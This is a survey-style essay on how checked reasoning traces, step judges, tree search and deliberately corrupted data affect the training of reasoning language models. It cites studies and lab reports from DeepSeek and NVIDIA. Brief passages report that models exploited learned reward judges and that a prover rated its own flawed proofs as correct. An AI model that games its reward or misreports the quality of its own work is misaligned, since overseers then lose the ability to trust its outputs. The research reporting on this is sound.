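On average, the searched traces did 0.8 points worse than the unsearched ones without the filter and 1.7 points better with it. The filter made more difference than the search, but the unsearched traces apparently never went through it. The paper describes the filter as a control on searched traces and puts a dash in the other rows of its table.

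The most important missing comparison is with unsearched traces filtered by intern score. Sun and colleagues already had these scores, which they computed to show that scores rise less often in unsearched traces than in searched ones. If the filter adds 2.5 points to searched traces, it might add as much to the unsearched set, which contains more weak traces, and the search would then contribute little or nothing.

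The last two rows weaken the case further. Without the image questions, the student averaged 0.4 points lower with searched and filtered traces than with unsearched ones. Better traces should have helped more in these runs, because the traces likely made up a larger share of the training data. In the full mix, they make up 183,150 of about 1.75 million final-stage examples, or roughly a tenth, and each trace appears about 22 times if all 8,328 are used. Removing the image questions would raise that share to about two thirds if the rest of the mix stayed the same.

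Sun and colleagues report a larger advantage for the search, 2.7 points. That figure matches the gap between the best run and the average of the two runs without search. One of those two runs also lacked the image questions, so part of the advantage comes from the extra data.

The paper gives the untrained model's score on three tests. On these, InternVL3-8B averaged 65.4% before training, 67.9% after training without reasoning traces, 69.5% after training with unsearched traces, and 71.5% after training with searched and filtered traces. Checking the traces therefore accounts for at most 2.0 points of the 6.1-point gain.

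Differences of this size could also be due to chance. On a test of 500 questions with accuracy near 75%, a single score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and scores would also vary between training runs that used different random choices.

The "unchecked" traces weren't entirely unchecked either. The mentors' prompt contains the correct answer, so if the control used the same prompt, few of its traces would have ended in a wrong answer. InternVL3-8B was both the student and one of the three intern models, so the search and the filter favoured traces that helped the student's own base model. Another student might benefit less.

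### Choosing among correct solutions

A cleaner way to isolate the effect of a step check is to apply it after an outcome check. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B as the student, after light training to divide its solutions into coherent steps. The student wrote several solutions per problem and learned only from its own solutions, so no stronger model supplied the reasoning. In the control, the researchers selected solutions by their final answer alone. In the other runs, a judge scored each step of the correct solutions, and the solution with the highest average score entered the training set.

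The six judges are all built from the same base model as the student. Three are simple classifiers that output only a verdict. The other three, called StepWiser, write an analysis of the step before giving a verdict. They learned to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them when their verdict matched a label.

The researchers sampled 16 completions after each step and tried three rules for turning the results into labels. The absolute rule counts a step as good if any completion succeeds, so it rates a step that lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55% as highly as one that raises it from 10% to 50%. The ratio rule compares the success rate after the step with the rate before it. The progress rule takes the success rate after the step and adds a bonus for improvement.

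The table shows the students' accuracy on MATH-500 and on 1,000 held-out problems from NuminaMath, the source of the training problems. It also gives each judge's *F* on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step.

| Selection of training traces | Judge's *F* | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 75.6% | 44.6% | 60.1% |
| Correct answer only | | 76.6% | 45.2% | 60.9% |
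| Classifier, absolute labels | 38.9% | 78.4% | 45.3% | 61.8% |
| Classifier, progress labels | 39.7% | 78.2% | 45.2% | 61.7% |
| Classifier, ratio labels | 35.7% | 78.2% | 45.7% | 61.9% |
| StepWiser, absolute labels | 53.8% | 79.0% | 46.1% | 62.5% |
| StepWiser, progress labels | 61.9% | 79.4% | 46.7% | 63.0% |
| StepWiser, ratio labels | 60.5% | 79.0% | 46.8% | 62.9% |

Training on solutions with a correct answer raised the average by 0.8 points. Choosing among those solutions with a step judge added another 0.8 to 2.1 points, with better judges generally adding more. The three classifiers, with an *F* below 40%, added about 0.9 points on average, and the three StepWiser judges added about 1.9. This is the best evidence in these studies that selecting traces with a judge that is better at finding errors produces a better student model.

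The differences are still small in absolute terms. Across both tests, the best student answered 29 more of the 1,500 questions correctly than the control did. If the two students disagreed on 15% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 15 questions, so the gap is just under two standard errors. The agreement among the six judges is weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be, because all six use the same control. If that control's training run was unlucky, every judge would appear to help.

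A judge that scores steps may also reward qualities other than correctness, such as a tidy layout or brevity. A control that selected the shortest correct solution would help rule this out. Because the selection used the average step score, the best set probably still included some solutions with a single bad step.

The judge used for the best student would be poor at pruning searches on hard problems. On the olympiad-level part of ProcessBench, it found the first error in 54% of wrong traces and accepted only 51% of correct ones. In a search, a false rejection could remove the only correct chain, but false rejections usually do little harm when a judge only ranks complete solutions, because another correct solution takes the rejected one's place.

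Xiong and colleagues also used StepWiser during answering. It rejected bad steps, and the untrained student rewrote them up to five times each. With the progress labels, this raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 63.2%. The student trained on that judge's selections reached 63.0% by writing a single chain. The two results have different starting points because the first used random sampling and the second always took the most probable token, but training seems to have provided much of the benefit of using the judge during answering.

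However, the judge required a lot of computation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, labelling the steps took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors, and training the judge took another five. A developer could have used that computation to sample many more solutions or more problems instead, and the study has no control for that.

### Using the discarded branches

A tree search uses much of its compute on chains that never enter the training data. Earlier methods such as ReST-MCTS\* keep correct chains from the search and discard the rest. *Learning from Contrasts* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the failed branches can improve the traces.

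They took about 15,000 problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B searched each one with 10 rollouts. Their method then works in four stages:

1. Take the shortest correct chain as the model solution.
2. Pair it with a wrong chain, favouring the ones the search visited most often, or with a correct but longer chain. A wrong chain with many visits is one that kept looking promising.
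3. Have a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, explain where the two chains part and why one is better.
4. Have GPT-5-mini write a new trace that follows the better strategy and avoids the mistake. Keep it if the final answer is correct.

For the baker's problem, the new trace might point out that the last 8 rolls come out of the oven and don't go to a customer, and then add them.

The student was DeepSeekMath-7B. The table gives its average accuracy on six mathematics tests after training on nominally 30,000 traces of each kind.

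| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct generation, apparently without the search | 45.1% |
| Best chain from each search | 47.7% |
| Best chain, rewritten by GPT-5-mini | 47.5% |
| Rewritten after comparison with a randomly chosen chain | 48.3% |
| Rewritten after comparison with the selected chains | 50.4% |

The third row is a control for the effect of rewriting. GPT-5-mini is much stronger than the model that ran the search, so it might have improved the traces simply by rewriting them. On average it didn't, so the 2.9 points between that row and the last seem to come from the comparison with other chains. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison for two other students, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, accuracy fell by 2.5 and 2.2 points.

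The gain over ordinary search data is less certain. The paper describes the ordinary set as the single best chain for each problem, which would give about 15,000 traces, not 30,000. If the set contained repeats, a fairer comparison is with the student trained on 15,000 of the new traces, which scored 48.6%, only 0.9 points above the best-chain student. Using three pairs per problem instead of ten lowered the average to 48.1%, so part of the benefit may come from training on several different solutions to the same problem.

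The paper's main claim is that its traces make training more data-efficient. The student trained on the 30,000 new traces scored 50.4%, compared with 48.3% for one trained on 590,000 traces that had passed an outcome check and 49.4% for one trained on a large set weighted toward difficult problems. Liu and colleagues say that these baselines drew on the same pool of searches. But 10 rollouts for each of 15,000 problems would yield about 150,000 complete chains, so it is unclear how that pool could supply 590,000 traces. The large sets may have come from elsewhere, in which case the traces being compared also came from different generators.

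The new traces helped most on long problems. On MATH problems with one to three steps, the student trained on them beat the one trained on the best chains by 2.3 points (76.8% against 74.5%). On problems with seven or more steps, it led by 9.8 points (38.2% against 28.4%). This fits the theory that small differences in accuracy per step add up over a long chain.

This pipeline has no step judge, since the search reward and the final filter both depend only on the answer. The critique can still catch some faulty steps that an answer check would miss. In one calculus problem, the search reached the correct answer by treating a wedge of a cylinder as half of the cylinder, without justification. GPT-5-mini identified the shortcut and replaced it with a proper integration. But it could also misdiagnose an error, and the pipeline would not catch that if the new trace still reached the right answer.

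Liu and colleagues also trained the same students on the mathematics part of OpenThoughts (2025), an open collection of reasoning traces. The table gives the average of the MATH and GSM8K scores.

| Student | OpenThoughts, 89,000 traces | New traces, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.8% | 58.7% |

The new traces led by 0.9 to 1.6 points with a third of the data, but they had an advantage because their problems came from the training sets of the same two tests. DeepSeekMath-7B reached only 66.8% on this measure when trained on the best chain from each search, even though those chains had the same advantage. OpenThoughts therefore did better here than ordinary search data, though with about three times as many traces.

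### How much the judge adds

The table shows what each comparison can isolate. The published scores appear to come from single training runs, so there is no measure of how much the differences would vary if the runs were repeated.

| Study | Training data | Student | Control | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Traces for 260,000 questions | Four models, 2 to 11 billion parameters | No training | +4.2 to +11.0 |
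| Yin and colleagues | Size not stated | Four models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Traces from another teacher | +2.4 to +19.6 on MATH |
| Sun and colleagues | Traces for up to 8,328 questions, plus other medical data | InternVL3-8B | Unsearched traces from a mentor | −0.8 without quality control, +1.7 with it |
| Xiong and colleagues, StepWiser | The student's own correct solutions | Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome check only | +0.8 to +2.1 |
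| Liu and colleagues | 30,000 traces | DeepSeekMath-7B | Best chain from each search | +2.7 |

The large differences between checked and unchecked traces come from the studies with the weakest controls. When the control traces came from the same models, the difference was at most about three points, and the largest such difference came from a pipeline without a step judge. In the two studies that best isolate the effect of step scores, by Sun and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues, the judge contributed between zero and two points. Learning from a stronger model, or from traces of a suitable length, made a bigger difference.

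A step judge may add little once an outcome check has removed the traces with wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues found a wrong step in 14% of the correctly answered grade-school solutions they examined. In a training set like that, even a perfect judge could improve only about one trace in seven. The judge has more to remove when chains are long or when a guess can reach the right answer, as on multiple-choice tests. StepWiser's training problems had answers that a program could verify, and most of its students' solutions were only six or seven steps long, so its two-point gain may underestimate what a good judge would add on harder material.

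## Training runs on deliberately wrong traces

Training student models on traces with known errors is another way to test how useful a judge is. If students learn as well from wrong steps as from right ones, removing wrong steps can't be what makes checked data useful. Any benefit would have to come from something else that the selection changes, such as the length or layout of the traces. If the errors do make students perform worse, the size of the drop gives a rough idea of how much a good judge could help.

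### Altered digits and broken order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took 4,618 traces in which the reasoning model QwQ had answered mathematics problems correctly, and altered the set in several ways. Each trace has a long section of thoughts, with second attempts and checks, followed by a tidy solution. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version of the set and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests.

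| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
| Original traces | 66.3% |
| As many traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| A third of the steps deleted | 62.3% |
| Two thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Two thirds of the steps replaced from other traces | 52.0% |

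Wrong content lowered the student's score by 2 to 4 points as long as some digits were right. Shuffling all the steps removed all the benefit of training. Inserting steps from other traces left the student worse than before training, even though those steps came from correct traces and the solution at the end stayed intact. The student trained on shuffled traces began over 92% of its answers with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

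The smaller differences are uncertain. One of the four tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and three of those problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost when training on traces with wrong answers.

A student can learn from traces in which 70% of the digits are random because the right digit is still the most probable one. A random digit matches the original a tenth of the time, so the right digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong one only 7%. When all digits are random, each appears 10% of the time and the student can only learn to write noise, which would explain the collapse to 2.7%.

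Errors that pass a judge are less likely to cancel out in this way. If all the generators misread "bakes 8 more" in the baker's problem as a further sale, their traces would all contain 16 − 8 = 8, and there would be no correct traces to offset them. A student's tolerance of random digits is therefore weak evidence that it would tolerate errors that the generators and the judge share.

The damage from shuffled steps also has limited relevance to tree search, because a search adds each step to an existing prefix and so rarely puts steps out of order. Missing steps are a more realistic problem. Deleting a third of the steps lowered the score by 4 points, about as much as randomizing 70% of the digits, and judges are poor at detecting omissions.

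### Traces that end in a wrong answer

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, used errors a model had made itself. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, producing 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. The researchers trained separate student models on the two sets. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for students trained with the standard objective.

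| Student | Before training | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on traces that ended in wrong answers, then tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, so the students did not simply memorize the wrong answers. With right-answer traces, it reached 36.4%.

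Wrong-answer traces can help when right ones are scarce. Adding 2,560 of them to 512 right-answer traces raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 20.4% to 26.4%. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all 1,000 collected traces scored 53.3% on HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest, while one trained on only the 421 with right answers scored 33.3%. Both comparisons also change the amount of data. In the second, filtering out wrong answers mostly removed long attempts at hard problems, so the student also lost practice on those problems.

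A trace with a wrong answer may still consist mostly of right steps. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the task is to multiply 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. Almost everything cancels, leaving 502. The wrong trace describes the cancellation correctly but starts from the second fraction and adds an extra one at the end, which gives 503/2. A student could still learn a good method from this trace. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces are like this, so their result mainly concerns small, local errors.

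Traces with right answers can also contain bad reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B. Four of the right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed, and six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems.

### Human-written traces as a control

Chandra and colleagues also trained students on solutions written by people and compared them with students trained on Gemma-2-27B's traces. They used 594 traces of each kind for GSM8K and 354 of each kind for MBPP, a set of Python tasks. For Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a varying target, they had 7,131 traces with right answers and 7,131 with wrong answers, but no human solutions. The table shows each student's highest test accuracy during training.

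| Task | Student | Human-written | Model, wrong answers | Model, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21% | 38% |

In every comparison here, training on a model's wrong-answer traces gave higher accuracy than training on correct human solutions. But the two differ in style as well as correctness, and style seems to explain much of the gap. Gemma-2-9B, a larger student, reached 30% accuracy on MATH when trained on the human solutions and 37% when trained on Gemma-2-27B's paraphrases of them, which was higher than with either kind of model-written trace. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a student learns more easily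 from text similar to what it would write itself.

The fairer comparison is between training on right and wrong answers from the same model. Right answers worked better on MATH, MBPP and Countdown, and slightly worse on GSM8K. The gap on Countdown is 17 to 20 points, far larger than in Yu and colleagues' tests. The untrained students solved almost no Countdown puzzles without examples, so they had little existing skill. The puzzle also requires an exact sequence of operations, so a wrong trace is less likely to be nearly right.

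### Raising the share of errors

In a harsher test, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write completely flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with right-answer traces in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mix. Its accuracy was 23% with no flawed traces, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. The untrained model scored 12% without examples in the prompt, so training on only flawed traces made it worse.

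Scattered errors seem to do less harm than whole traces of nonsense. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrupted 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps in a training set for Qwen3-4B and found no significant loss.

Irrelevant steps in training traces can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even if the rest of each trace is correct. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained Gemma-3-4B on short GSM8K solutions with right answers and varied the number of steps inserted from other problems. Accuracy fell from 59.0% with no inserted steps to 50.1% with two, 41.3% with four and 23.0% with eight. The insertions also made the solutions much longer, but length alone can't explain the fall, since a student trained on long solutions from Gemini reached 66.7%.

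Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found that training on realistic errors can also reduce accuracy. They sorted a small model's real mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. A program then planted one such error in a correct GSM8K trace and recalculated the later steps to match. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on 361 versions of the data with different error types, positions and proportions. At least one of two attempts was right on 43.6% of test problems after training on clean data, compared with an average of 13.8% when every trace contained an error.

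This average includes versions with a correct trace and a wrong final answer, so part of the fall may come from training the student to write wrong answers. Still, the result differs greatly from that for Qwen2.5-32B. OLMo-2-1B is a much weaker model, which solved 22% of the problems in a single attempt before training. The planted errors are also consistent within each trace, because every later step builds on them, whereas random digits contradict one another.

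### Traces from the wrong problem

In the most extreme tests, the trace has nothing to do with the question. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each of its 500,000 examples contained a maze, a record of how the standard A\* search algorithm explores it, and a correct path. For the "swapped" version, they gave each maze the record from a different maze but kept its own correct path. A program checked every record the trained models wrote.

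Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* with computer-generated school mathematics, where a program can also check each step. Their student models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems with up to 15 operations. The table shows the share of correct paths or answers.

| Student and test | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
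| New model, mazes like the training ones | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| New model, mazes with long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes like the training ones | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| New model, mathematics with up to 15 operations | 87.6% | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| New model, mathematics with exactly 15 operations | 24.7% | 98.8% | 19.9% |

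In the first two rows, swapped traces were about as useful as correct ones, although the model trained on them never wrote a valid record for the maze it was given. The other rows show no such benefit. Qwen3-8B, already a trained language model, did no better with swapped traces than with none, while correct traces gave it a clear lead on the long corridors. In mathematics, swapped traces were slightly worse than none, and only correct traces enabled the student to solve long problems. Writing extra text of a regular form may help a new model compute paths, but this benefit evidently doesn't extend to every task or model.

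Real training sets mix good and bad traces, and a mixture may be harder to learn from than a set that is all good or all bad. In a smaller maze experiment with 50,000 examples, accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped some of the traces, and recovered when they swapped nearly all of them. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. This suggests that a judge could help by removing a minority of odd traces, even if a student could have learned from a set made up entirely of them.

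Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the beginnings of otherwise correct traces. Accuracy on 15-operation problems was 98.5% with the first 10% of sentences scrambled, almost the same as with clean traces, but 74.9% with the first 30% scrambled. The scrambled text is unreadable, but it still contains the names and intermediate values that the later steps need, so the student could presumably use it.

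### Errors that the final answer does not reveal

Nearly all these results measure only whether the final answer is right, which may be enough if nobody reads the steps. But in the mathematics test, the student trained on swapped traces answered 82% of problems correctly and wrote no valid traces, so anyone who relied on its reasoning to understand or check an answer would have been misled. The student trained on slightly scrambled traces also wrote no valid ones, though it was as accurate as the student trained on clean traces.

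Even a student model trained on clean data can write invalid steps on harder problems. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of this student's right answers came with an invalid trace. About half of those traces had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing the steps with the problem.

Wrong steps may also matter more when traces teach new facts. A student that knows arithmetic can often recover from "3 × 12 = 38" because it has seen the correct product many times. If a medical trace gives the wrong dose for a rare drug, the student may have no better information to correct it. Yu and colleagues trained students on science questions and again found little difference between right-answer and wrong-answer traces. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, Qwen3-4B scored 34.8% after training on right-answer traces and 36.4% after training on wrong-answer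 traces. But GPQA's questions differ from the training questions, so these scores don't show whether the student learned the false statements in its training data.

### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. Misra and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning on GSM8K, students from all levels of corruption scored about 60%. The worst version was 1.8 points below the student that started with clean traces.

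Fine-tuning still mattered, since reinforcement learning without it reached only 35.0%. Fine-tuning first on just eight short examples with nonsense sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised the final result to 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for the full set of correct traces and 60.9% for eight similar examples with correct sums. The large gap between the two eight-example sets suggests that chance affects these runs by several points, so the apparent advantage of the nonsense sums is doubtful. The general recovery is much more convincing because it occurred across hundreds of versions.

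This recovery depends on known answers that the student sometimes reaches. On problems the student never solves, there is no success to reinforce, and the quality of its starting point may matter much more. Reinforcement learning on final answers also doesn't correct wrong steps that don't affect the result. In one of Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiments, this training raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of those paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In their other main experiment, accuracy rose and validity stayed high.

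### Form or content

One reading of these results is that traces mainly teach a student to divide a problem into parts, write down intermediate results, check them and continue long enough to finish. On this reading, the student already has most of the knowledge it needs and learns to use it. This would explain why Qwen2.5-32B tolerated random digits but not shuffled steps, and why students could improve on problems for which they had seen only wrong answers. *State over Tokens* (2025) goes further and treats the written steps as a store for the state of a computation, which need not match what the words mean to a reader. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that errors can even be useful if the trace goes on to correct them, because they can teach a student to verify its work and backtrack.

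The other reading is that correctness matters but these tests measure it poorly. Traces with wrong answers still contain many correct steps, and some steps are wrong even in traces that reach the right answer. Most of the student models could also do much of the task before training. The tests usually score the final answer, and several experiments left a correct answer in the altered traces, which may hide some of the damage. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows this effect in models that read a reasoning chain in their prompt. When the reasoning was corrupted but the answer line was correct, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters still answered correctly 95% and 99% of the time.

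The first reading fits capable students and familiar mathematics well, where a judge that removes occasional wrong steps can probably add only a few points. The second fits the larger losses on Countdown, with OLMo-2-1B and with fully flawed traces, but not the success of swapped traces in mazes. Neither reading has been put to the most relevant test, which would train students on steps that a judge accepted but people found to be wrong. Researchers could vary the share of such steps and check the students' reasoning as well as their answers to measure directly how much harm a judge's false acceptances do.

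## What laboratories report from practice

Most published training experiments use small student models. Technical reports from companies that train large models show which methods those companies kept using at a scale few academic groups can reach. The reports are weaker evidence of why a method was kept, because companies choose what to publish and seldom train a second large model as a control. For example, NVIDIA's model card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists both the collection and the labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

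### Why DeepSeek dropped step judges and tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an early open-weight reasoning model. Unusually, the paper also lists failed attempts, including process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search. It came out in January 2025 and later in *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team added technical details after comments from peer reviewers, including the kinds of data it had used.

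It gives three reasons against process reward models:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and labelling by people doesn't scale.
- A model that trains against such a judge learns to exploit it. Retraining the judge takes more compute and complicates the whole process.

Guo and colleagues still consider these judges good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but they found the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. They also see a problem with predicting the final reward from an unfinished trace, since later steps in a long trace may revise or contradict earlier ones.

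For the tree search, they had a model mark its reasoning steps with tags, while a value model estimated which partial solutions were promising. They trained both models on the results and repeated the process. Because there are far more possible continuations than in chess, they limited how far the search could extend each node, which could leave it stuck on a mediocre approach. The value model guides every step, and they found it hard to train one precise enough for the results to keep improving.

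The paper gives no figures for either failure and says the methods may still work. The failures don't apply directly to CoMCTS, which pools four generators and has no trained value model. Exploitation of the judge is also less of a danger when the judge filters a fixed set of traces once, because the student can't keep adjusting its output to raise the score.

### Reinforcement learning with an outcome check

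DeepSeek instead rewarded final answers. For each question, the model writes 16 solutions. A program compares each answer with the known one, or runs tests if the answer is code, and a smaller set of rules checks the format. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares each solution's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}.$$

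Training makes solutions with a positive *A* more probable and those with a negative *A* less probable. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the baker's problem end in the correct answer, 24, and all 16 have the right format. The correct attempts each get an *A* of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same value, including those in wrong steps.

Despite this crude signal, accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any step judge or human-written traces. Some of the skill may have come from the base model's training data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

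They also chose questions that suited the check. The reasoning set included 26,000 mathematics problems with short answers and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, but no proofs, because proofs are hard to check. The science questions had four to eight options, so a model could still guess the right answer by chance.

To train the final model, Guo and colleagues sampled several traces per question from a partly trained version and kept those with correct answers, a procedure called rejection sampling. When an answer couldn't be checked by rules, DeepSeek-V3 judged it against a reference answer. They also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning traces, and they added 200,000 other examples.

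A 32-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on this data scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a Qwen model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%. Outcome-checked traces from a strong teacher can therefore be very effective, but without a step-checked version of the data for comparison, we can't tell what a step judge would have added.

The team did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no exact check exists. They used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led the model to exploit the reward.

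### A judge for proofs

Ten months later, DeepSeek returned to the proofs it had left out. A proof often has no final answer to compare, and even a correct answer can come from an invalid argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a judge, called a verifier, to grade whole proofs. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

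The training runs in a loop:

1. Train the verifier. A model writes proofs for problems drawn from a set of 17,503, and mathematicians grade a sample. The verifier lists the faults it finds in a proof and gives a grade. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its grade and the expert's.
2. Check its criticisms. A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade for invented reasons. Experts therefore rate the criticisms too, and a second judge, the meta-verifier, learns from their ratings. Its score then multiplies the verifier's reward.
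3. Train the prover. The verifier's grade becomes the reward for a model that writes proofs. The prover must also assess its own proof.
4. Label new proofs. As the prover improves, its errors become harder to spot. These proofs, once graded, become training data for the next verifier, and the loop starts again.

With the meta-verifier, the average quality score of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier gave those scores, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it, so an independent test would be more convincing.

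Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment in the third stage because a prover asked to write a proof and check it in one go tended to rate the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They based 76% of the reward on the proof's grade and 24% on the self-assessment. Only a correct proof that the prover rates as correct earns the full reward of 1. A proof with minor gaps earns 0.62 if the prover assesses it accurately and at most 0.50 if the prover rates it perfect. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the prover describes the flaws accurately and nothing if the prover rates it perfect.

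To label proofs automatically in the fourth stage, the verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a fault. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If the meta-verifier confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a grade of 1. Unclear cases are sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts but give no figure.

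This rule differs from a majority vote because a few analyses can fail a proof that most of them pass, if their criticism holds up. The rule reduces false acceptances when the verifier detects the flaw at least occasionally. If the verifier detects a flaw in 10% of independent readings, 64 readings would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time, but a proof with a flaw it never detects would still pass.

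For contest problems, the finished model searches over whole proofs rather than a tree of steps. It starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round it takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight analyses and writes a revision for every pair. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

Human experts graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. These grades are good evidence that the system as a whole works. The experiments include no prover trained without the meta-verifier, so the meta-verifier's contribution is unknown.

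DeepSeek soon reused the method to train Speciale, a general-purpose variant of DeepSeek-V3.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that Speciale reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2025 International and China Mathematical Olympiads.

### Training traces in 2026

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open-weight model, describes the model's training data in unusual detail. The traces come from several teacher models, including three DeepSeek models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Z.ai's GLM-5. Each teacher writes complete responses for particular domains, whereas the teachers in the academic pipelines build chains together. The filter also depends on the domain.

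| Domain | Source of the responses | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | gpt-oss-120b | Rejection sampling |
| Programs for graphics processors | DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b | Compilation, numerical tests, then the fastest valid program |
| Hardware design | Existing designs, with descriptions by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b | Syntax checks, then human-written criteria for whether design and description match |
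| Science | The recipe of an earlier Nemotron model | A language model judges format and reasoning quality |
| Chat | GLM-5 | A reward model picks the best of several responses |

NVIDIA also used 3.7 million mathematics traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Speciale. Speciale supplied further examples of writing, checking and correcting proofs, so DeepSeek's work on judging proofs now helps to train NVIDIA's model.

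For coding agents, NVIDIA's filters check for signs of careless work, such as malformed tool calls, leftover debugging code, and edits the agent never tested. Simple rules can perform most of these process checks without judging whether the reasoning is valid.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar approach. The developers created logic problems with verifiable answers and used rejection sampling on the solutions. For coding and agent tasks, they built large numbers of environments that can execute the model's actions.

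Both Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek's newer model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also learn from more than ten specialist teachers through on-policy distillation. The student writes its own solution, and the teacher for that domain supplies its probabilities for each token. In NVIDIA's version, the basic score for a token *yₜ*, given the text before it, is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t).$$

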